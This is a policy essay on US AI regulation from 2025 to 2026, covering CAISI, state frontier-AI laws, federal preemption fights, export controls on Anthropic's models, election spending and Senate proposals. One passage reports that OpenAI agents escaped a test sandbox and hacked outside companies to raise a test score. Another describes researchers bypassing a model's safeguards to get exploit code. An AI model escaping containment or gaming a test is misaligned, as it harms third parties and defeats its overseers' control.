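In February 2025 NIST, the American institute's parent agency, was reportedly about to dismiss as many as 500 of its roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the cuts would target employees still on probation, who made up most of the institute's staff. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had just announced that she was leaving.

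On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its duties. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour, but the list mentions this only for adversaries' systems, which leaves less room for the worry that Kyle had kept. It would also defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Because CAISI tests models too, this promotional duty gives it a mild form of the dual mandate that Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954.

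People who cared about AI safety disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission had continued under a new name. Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a shift from long-term risk towards speed and global competition.

Testing continued and expanded. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had not joined when the institute was new. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and completed more than forty evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers could see what a model could do. Some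 of the original experts stayed. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in mid-2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### Did the security label protect them?

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) groups the plan's more than ninety policy goals under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on managing AI risks. But it accepted that the most powerful models might create new national security dangers, and it wanted CAISI to test for them. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*,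 named the section on these dangers first among the plan's promising parts. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the plan's call for investment in understanding and controlling models.

The centre did not get enough money for these tasks. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that doing all of them properly would cost at least $84 million a year, and that the bare minimum would cost about $26 million. The centre had about $15 million, part of it a loan. According to Transformer, its British counterpart had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, so it was not trying to underfund the centre. But the plan only recommended what agencies should do, and no company had to submit its models to the centre for testing or act on the results.

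The centre also had little protection from the White House. In April 2026 officials removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because they disliked his former employer, Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took details of the new testing agreements off its website without explanation. In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

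Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt in a letter asking the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He agreed that the National Security Agency should have a part in testing, but argued that open results help other researchers and that the centre's reports on Chinese models had warned American businesses about unsafe products. The halt either had exceptions or did not last, because the centre's web page later listed a 16 June assessment of a Chinese model. That page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also shows that the government had renamed the centre a second time. It lists almost the same duties as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

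Calling the work "security" probably saved it, since that gave Republicans a reason to support an office Biden had created. It also made secrecy easier to justify. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But the institutes' main achievement in 2024 was publishing an awkward result about an American company's model, and because they have no power over releases, they have little influence if they can't publish.

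### The ten-year ban and the 99 to 1 vote

Congress had passed no law on advanced AI, so anyone who wanted binding rules had to go to the states. The R Street Institute reported more than a thousand AI bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in state legislatures, and argued that a patchwork of state rules would discourage investment and weaken the country against China. In May 2025, Altman told a Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous", although he had asked senators for a licensing system two years before. He also said he could hardly imagine complying with fifty sets of rules. His concern about compliance was reasonable, but most bills never become law, and many of the thousand did not concern the most capable models.

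House Republicans' budget bill, which passed the House on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulated AI. There were no federal rules to take the place of those laws, unlike in 1996, when Congress stopped towns from judging the safety of phone masts but left them with federal limits on radio emissions.

Republicans chose the budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But every part of such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on new broadband funding. States that enforced their AI laws would lose the money.

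Opposition to the ban grew quickly during June. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress against it, and seventeen Republican governors followed. Child-safety groups and unions joined them, as did musicians who wanted to protect a 2024 Tennessee law against AI imitations of singers' voices. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the House bill, said she had not known the ban was in it. Groups worried about catastrophic risks also campaigned against the ban. Most other opponents had different concerns but also wanted to keep the states free to act, so the safety groups gained allies whom warnings about loss of control probably would not have persuaded.

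Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican behind the Kids Online Safety Act, negotiated a compromise with Cruz on 29 June. The ban would last five years and would spare state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, unless those laws put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that companies could use this condition to challenge almost any law. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to delete the whole ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed.

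The count greatly overstates the opposition. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters knew they would lose and had nothing to gain by going on record for an unpopular provision. Cruz voted to delete it, yet he still wanted a moratorium that autumn, as Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* reported. Republicans held 53 seats and the vice president could break a tie, so four Republican defections were enough to defeat the provision if every Democrat opposed it. The vote is good evidence that Cruz could not find fifty supporters, but it doesn't show whether fifty-one senators or eighty disliked the idea.

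### What the states passed

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Most of the law applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report on each new model, tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, and not punish employees who report dangers. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

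New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, that June. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with text close to California's. The final law still gives companies just 72 hours to report an incident, but the highest fine for a first violation fell to $1 million.

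Illinois went a little further with a law its governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
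|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |

The sponsors of these laws dropped the power to stop a release in order to get them passed. Wiener also dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. The fines are also small, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover.

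The laws still improve on the promises companies made at the White House in 2023, because a company that publishes a safety plan in California and then ignores it now breaks the law. But companies largely write their own plans, so a company can keep its legal risk low by promising little. An outside auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, but audits do less to fix a weak plan.

### The December order and the March framework

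The senators who had defeated the ban did not agree on a federal law to replace it. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. The Senate sent their bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. Cruz's own bill would let companies apply for waivers of up to ten years from federal regulations.

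That autumn Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the yearly defence bill, but gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his officials judged too burdensome. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he needed judges to agree with him or Congress to act. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would leave the states' child-safety laws alone. The fight over Blackburn's compromise had shown how much those laws mattered to Republicans. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order.

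The White House sent Congress its legislative framework in March 2026, again asking it to override state laws. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, hoped for a bill that year, but Republicans disagreed about much of the content. According to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*, they were divided over companies' liability for harm to children, payment for the copyrighted work that AI companies use, and data centres. When the Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google that month, Hawley called for a ban on AI chatbots for minors, but Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, did not think the verdict was a "bombshell". Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Senator Mark Warner called a proposal by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction "idiocy".

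### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, who had led the House task force in 2024, tried again for a bipartisan bill. On 4 June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft with the support of two more members from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the main terms. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still have regulated how people use one. It would also have moved the main safety duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws to the federal level, where state attorneys general could have enforced them.

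In return, Congress would have required large developers to publish safety plans that covered, among other things, the risk that a model used inside the company might evade human oversight. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. Developers would also have needed a federally licensed auditor, but Transformer noted that they would not have had to follow the auditor's recommendations. CAISI would have run the licensing scheme, and the draft authorised $100 million for it.

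Within a year, supporters of preemption were conceding much more to get it. In 2025 they had asked for ten years without state AI rules and offered no federal rules in return. Obernolte offered binding federal duties and asked for a three-year preemption that covered only state rules on AI development.

Most of the groups Obernolte needed still rejected the draft. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by today's state laws into a national maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought its protections were too weak to justify preempting state laws. The main union federation and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the preemption clause, according to the Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI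 divides Democrats in Congress*. A commission of House Democrats co-led by Ted Lieu, who had been Obernolte's partner on the 2024 task force, said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment".

Republican leaders did not adopt the draft either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but wanted the Energy and Commerce Committee to write the bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described the draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that its opponents also included industry groups.

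The draft's critics took a risk by refusing it. State laws can go further than the draft and legislators can pass them sooner, but the existing ones had smaller fines, and only Illinois was about to require audits. Anyone who expected Congress to offer better terms after the November elections had good reason to wait, but those who feared a serious accident within three years might have preferred the federal duties.

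### How bipartisan was Congress by June 2026?

That same month, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS published a survey of what members of Congress thought about AI. She collected their public statements and the bills they had sponsored, and sorted members as critical of AI, positive or mixed. She then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with her label. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, and she reclassified some of them as a result. She found enough material to classify 256 members, just under half of Congress.

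| | Critical | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Nearly 60% | Under 15% |
| Republicans | Under 15% | Nearly 70% |

Mathur acknowledged that her method was subjective. She was likely to count a member as critical for sponsoring a bill to preserve state AI laws, and as positive for wanting faster permits for data centres, but a member could easily support both. The survey therefore measures support for regulation at least as much as enthusiasm for the technology. It also leaves out members who had said little about AI, who may have had weaker views.

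The labels also depended partly on complaints from members' offices. Mathur first classed a dozen more Democrats as critical, about 9 percent of those she classified, but moved them to mixed after their staff protested that "critical" was too simple. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive about AI. Some Democrats evidently wanted to regulate AI without looking hostile to it.

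These problems with the method can't explain a gap this large. By June 2026, promotion was no longer the first priority of both parties in Congress. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back". But nobody she interviewed on the Republican side opposed all regulation.

Voters were less divided than their representatives, at least about local AI data centres. The Miami Herald cited a Gallup poll from March 2026 in which 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposed an AI data centre in their area.

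## AI since June 2026: new demands for oversight

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The news alarmed the Trump administration, which had spent more than a year removing rules on AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says the news pushed officials to act as the industry's gatekeeper, which no American government had done before.

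In May, Trump postponed a ceremony for signing an AI order because he worried that such a policy could weaken the country's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed an order on 2 June.

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump again rejected "overly burdensome regulation". He told the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily show the government such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. They could choose those partners together with officials. The order did not authorise compulsory licences or approval.

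The tests covered only hacking. Trump did not ask anyone to check whether a model might deceive its developers or escape their control. The agencies in charge only had to consult the Commerce Department, where the government's existing AI testers worked. OpenAI responded that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments", according to the law firm Haug Partners, which doubted that the order would have much effect unless developers saw some advantage in taking part.

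### Anthropic withdraws two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

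The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It thought that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

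Anthropic then tried the one working demonstration of the Amazon method on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model tested could produce the same code, including some of the company's own weaker models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government's behaviour is consistent with it. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. They lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the method in over 99 percent of cases, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

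The legal basis was weak too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners of every nationality. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but a Fable 5 user receives only answers, not the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. The department could argue that a rival can copy a model by collecting enough of its answers, as Anthropic has warned, but the department's own rules say that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

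### Safety, security or discretion?

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* pointed out that the government had done something like what safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long wanted. Officials had decided a model was too dangerous and taken it off the market. But they had acted without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and only after customers had started to rely on the model.

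The Commerce Department acted for security reasons, and safety campaigners have no reason to object to that, since a model that helps people break into networks is dangerous whatever officials call the problem. But the department relied on its own discretion rather than on rules. A regulator with a published standard would have had to explain why Fable 5 failed it and other models passed. The department instead sent a confidential letter, which the public saw only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

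The lack of a standard also makes the motive impossible to judge. The Defense Department had been trying since February to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. Officials may have feared a cyberattack or wanted to punish a company they disliked, and the same letter would have served either purpose.

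Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the confusion on officials' earlier dismissal of the risks. As a result, he told Politico, they had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the experts they needed, which left an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models (PYMNTS). Khan served in a Democratic administration, but the condition of the Commerce Department's testing centre supports his account. It was short of money and had lost its new director in April.

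### Approval in practice

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July the administration allowed a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the order, the export controls and the limits on GPT-5.6 together amount to a licensing system, even though no single step created one.

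The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a fierce critic of Trump, but others reached a similar view. The law firm Spencer Fane observed that the criminal penalties behind an export order make a voluntary framework coercive in practice. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for releases. That was true in the narrow sense that OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just watched Anthropic lose its two best models for more than two weeks.

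In early August the administration finished the framework that Trump's order had called for, but decided not to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework does not restrict open models after release, so it does little about a capable Chinese model that anybody can download. Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

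Some secrecy is reasonable for tests of hacking ability, but the rules were secret too. Opponents of the Fermi reactor could at least challenge its permit in court, but when a company delays a model because officials have asked it to, there is no decision for anyone to challenge.

Anthropic has promised government officials earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside their testers, and computing power for their research. Officials probably need all of this, because they have too little of their own. But accepting it would make them depend on a company they oversee, a difficulty reactor reviewers also faced in 1956, when they depended on applicants.

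### The employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a test of hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training models.

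The June order arose from officials' worry that criminals and foreign states would use a model to break into networks. In this incident, OpenAI lost control of its own agents during a test. A 30-day review before release would not have prevented it, because OpenAI was still testing the agents internally.

A week later 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that the companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said no company or country could risk slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. As Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,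 OpenAI, and Meta*, the tools were for use if one ever became necessary.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The letter is therefore better evidence of what the companies were willing to support than of what their employees privately believed.

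Mowshowitz thought the letter needed cautious wording to attract so many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the signatures did not justify it. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of destroying civilisation, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement by praising better commutes. He also doubted that the "security measures" in the letter could restrain machines much more intelligent than people.

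The AI employees asked for a slowdown while they kept working, whereas biologists in 1974 had stopped their riskiest experiments before asking for rules. The employees had a reason to continue that the biologists mostly lacked, because a company that stopped would lose customers and investors to its rivals. Axios estimated that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. American officials also feared that a slowdown would let China take the lead.

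### From resignation to legislation

On 4 September the lead sponsors of what they called the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI made a similar appeal. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they described recent behaviour by AI models as a "warning shot" and urged the companies to slow down together. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They had achieved more than anyone in Congress, but none of their laws lets a state official stop a release, and they evidently did not expect the laws to be enough.

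Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention to the risk. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. Such estimates are personal judgements that can't be checked against past cases. They still matter politically, because a fear is harder to dismiss as ignorant when the people building the technology share it.

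Amodei also called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. The attacks used familiar methods, and ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of them, so they strengthened the case for better computer security more than the case for slowing research.

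Amodei turned his call into a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. The plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

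According to Axios, Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture". He has an argument, because outside testing and risk assessments would cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they would a new competitor. Altman faced the same suspicion when he proposed licensing in 2023. The main reply, made in the employees' letter, is that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone, so a rule has to bind all of them. The waiting period would also hurt the leading company most, since its rivals could catch up while it waited.

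The charge was premature by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Congress had not yet changed any policy. The plan might become a barrier to newcomers if Congress set the thresholds low or let the leading companies write the tests. It would be hard to call the plan a barrier if its duties applied only to the few companies with the most capable models.

Anthropic also announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This was a sacrifice for the company, which is some evidence that Amodei was sincere. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which supports his claim that one company's restraint achieves little.

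### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides of the argument raised money for the elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favoured a light national standard in place of state laws. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded its main opponent, Public First. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy group $20 million. Meta funded separate committees to influence state elections.

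*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, gives the most detailed count of the spending, based on the networks' federal filings. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the figures.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Both networks, primaries | $50.7 million |
| Part of that sum spent for or against Alex Bores | $21.3 million |
| Leading the Future, general election, to 26 October | $7.4 million |
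| Leading the Future, cash left | $34 million |

Terpstra (2026), in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, put the spending in the tens of millions at the end of September, consistent with Sledge's count. Figures above $100 million usually describe what donors had promised or given, much of which the groups had not spent on candidates. A count of federal races omits state contests, where super PACs on both sides were active by August, according to Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which makes the money harder to follow. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

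Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary in effect decides the seat. Leading the Future spent heavily against him, while groups that favoured regulation spent to help him. In June he lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member.

Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its spending may not have caused it. Lasher had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, and had his endorsement. Bores said the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI". The contest may matter more as a warning to state legislators that the industry may spend millions to end their careers if they sponsor AI bills. Any bills that legislators decide not to introduce for this reason would not show up in a count of election wins and losses.

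The networks mostly avoided close contests in the general election. The Intercept found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive races. If their total was about $60 million, roughly $3 million went to those races, so much of Leading the Future's $7.4 million probably went to candidates who were likely to win or lose anyway. Spending on safe seats can buy future legislators' goodwill and give a group an impressive list of winners without changing any results.

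In November, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had supported lost. The super PACs also lost their largest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

That claim goes too far, because Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and a national swing of that size would have defeated many Republicans whoever paid for their advertisements. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). To show that AI decided a race, researchers would have to compare similar candidates with and without the industry's money, or find voters who changed their minds because of it. The results show that the money did not protect the industry's candidates in a bad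 year for their party. Investors may have drawn a stronger conclusion, since technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote.

People could act more directly against data centres, because local governments often decide whether to allow them, and some communities voted on the question themselves. The Center for American Progress thinks public distrust of AI increasingly shows up as anger at these buildings. But residents also have ordinary reasons to object, such as electricity bills, water use and noise. A vote against a data centre can slow the industry in one place, but it is weak evidence of whether voters want the government to test models.

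### Proposals in Congress

The most important federal negotiations were between Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms, which Reuters learned in September from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. The senators had not published a text.

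Their bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

The concessions needed to secure preemption had grown again since Jay Obernolte published his Great American AI Act in June, because Cruz was now discussing a power to stop an AI release.

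The bill's effect would depend on details the senators had not settled, above all who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. If the companies did the testing, officials would have to decide whether to block a model using evidence from the company that wanted to release it. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats would not cover what happened at OpenAI in July, and neither would any power that applies only once a company wants to release a model.

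Amodei's plan goes further, because it would also let the government block training. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. It is as concerned about abuse by the president as about danger from AI. Anthropic took a similar position in June, when it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process set by statute. By late 2026, a leading company, a liberal think tank and a Republican committee chairman were all willing to consider a power that Congress did not come close to creating in 2023.

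Other proposals were at an earlier stage. The Center for American Progress described the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors later revised, and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with these questions. The SAFE AI Act existed only as an outline, so its enforcement is hard to compare with that of the others. A proposed select committee on AI could give critics a hearing, but such committees usually investigate rather than write laws, so it would have less power than the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy once had.

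By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Trump's June order remained in force, but it bound federal agencies, not companies, and the framework officials wrote under it was voluntary and unpublished. Only one of the three state laws on frontier AI, California's, had taken effect. An export-control letter was still the only method the federal government had used to force a company to withdraw a model.

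## Institutional features that kept risk work alive

When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, no law required officials to study the danger first or to publish their reasons. Nuclear power, aviation and biotechnology had institutions with such duties, and some of them kept working through decades when both parties wanted those industries to grow.

The table compares seven features of such institutions in the United States. "Helped" means the feature led to at least one decision or disclosure about a risk. "Weak" means the feature existed but changed little, and "uncertain" means the record is unclear. Someone who weighed the cases differently would change several entries.

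| Feature | Nuclear power | Aviation | Biotechnology | Telecoms | Social media | AI, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator separate from promoter | Uncertain | Uncertain | Helped | None | Weak | None |
| Expert advisers or accident investigators | Helped | Helped | Helped | Weak | None | Weak |
| State and local authority | Weak | None | Helped | None over radiation | Helped | Uncertain |
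| Courts that demand reasons | Helped | Uncertain | Helped | Weak | Uncertain | None so far |
| Liability for harm | Weak | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Helped | Uncertain |
| Incident reports and whistleblowers | Weak before 1979 | Helped | Weak | Uncertain | Helped | Uncertain |
| Risk research with its own budget | Uncertain | Uncertain | Weak | Weak | None | Weak |

### A regulator separate from the promoter

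An agency that only regulates can refuse an application without failing at another part of its job. This matters most when nobody in power wants a refusal. The best American example comes from gene therapy. The Food and Drug Administration, which had no duty to promote the research, shut down the University of Pennsylvania's trials after Jesse Gelsinger's death. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a less certain case, because its biggest changes followed the Three Mile Island accident rather than the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission.

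The main counterexample is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved the 737 MAX long after it had lost its duty to promote aviation. Separating regulation from promotion does not give a regulator engineers who know a product as well as its maker's engineers do. It can also make a regulator too cautious, which is how supporters of nuclear power see the NRC.

### Fixed terms and secure budgets

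Congress has often tried to protect regulators from the president by giving their leaders fixed terms. Fixed terms seem to delay political control more than they prevent it. *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Wood and Waterman, 1991) tracked outputs such as inspections and penalties at seven agencies around the time Ronald Reagan replaced Jimmy Carter. All seven agencies responded to politicians, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members have fixed terms. New appointments had more effect than budgets or legislation.

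Insulating an agency from the president may help it survive. In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), David Lewis found that agencies Congress had insulated in this way lasted longer than others. But Congress may insulate the agencies it already means to keep, and an agency that lasts does not necessarily regulate strictly.

Much of this protection is now gone. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, although a separate decision kept a Federal Reserve governor in office for now (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) lists the Consumer Product Safety Commission among the other agencies whose protections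 are now in doubt. If Congress created an AI commission with fixed terms, a president could probably dismiss its members too.

Even a secure budget may weaken oversight if it comes from the regulated industry. In a 2018 working paper, Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela found that American bank regulators were more lenient towards banks that paid them higher fees. The FDA has collected fees from drug companies since 1992, and in return it accepted deadlines for its reviews. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. Money from Congress avoids this problem, but Congress can cut it off when both parties want to promote the industry.

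### Advisers and accident investigators

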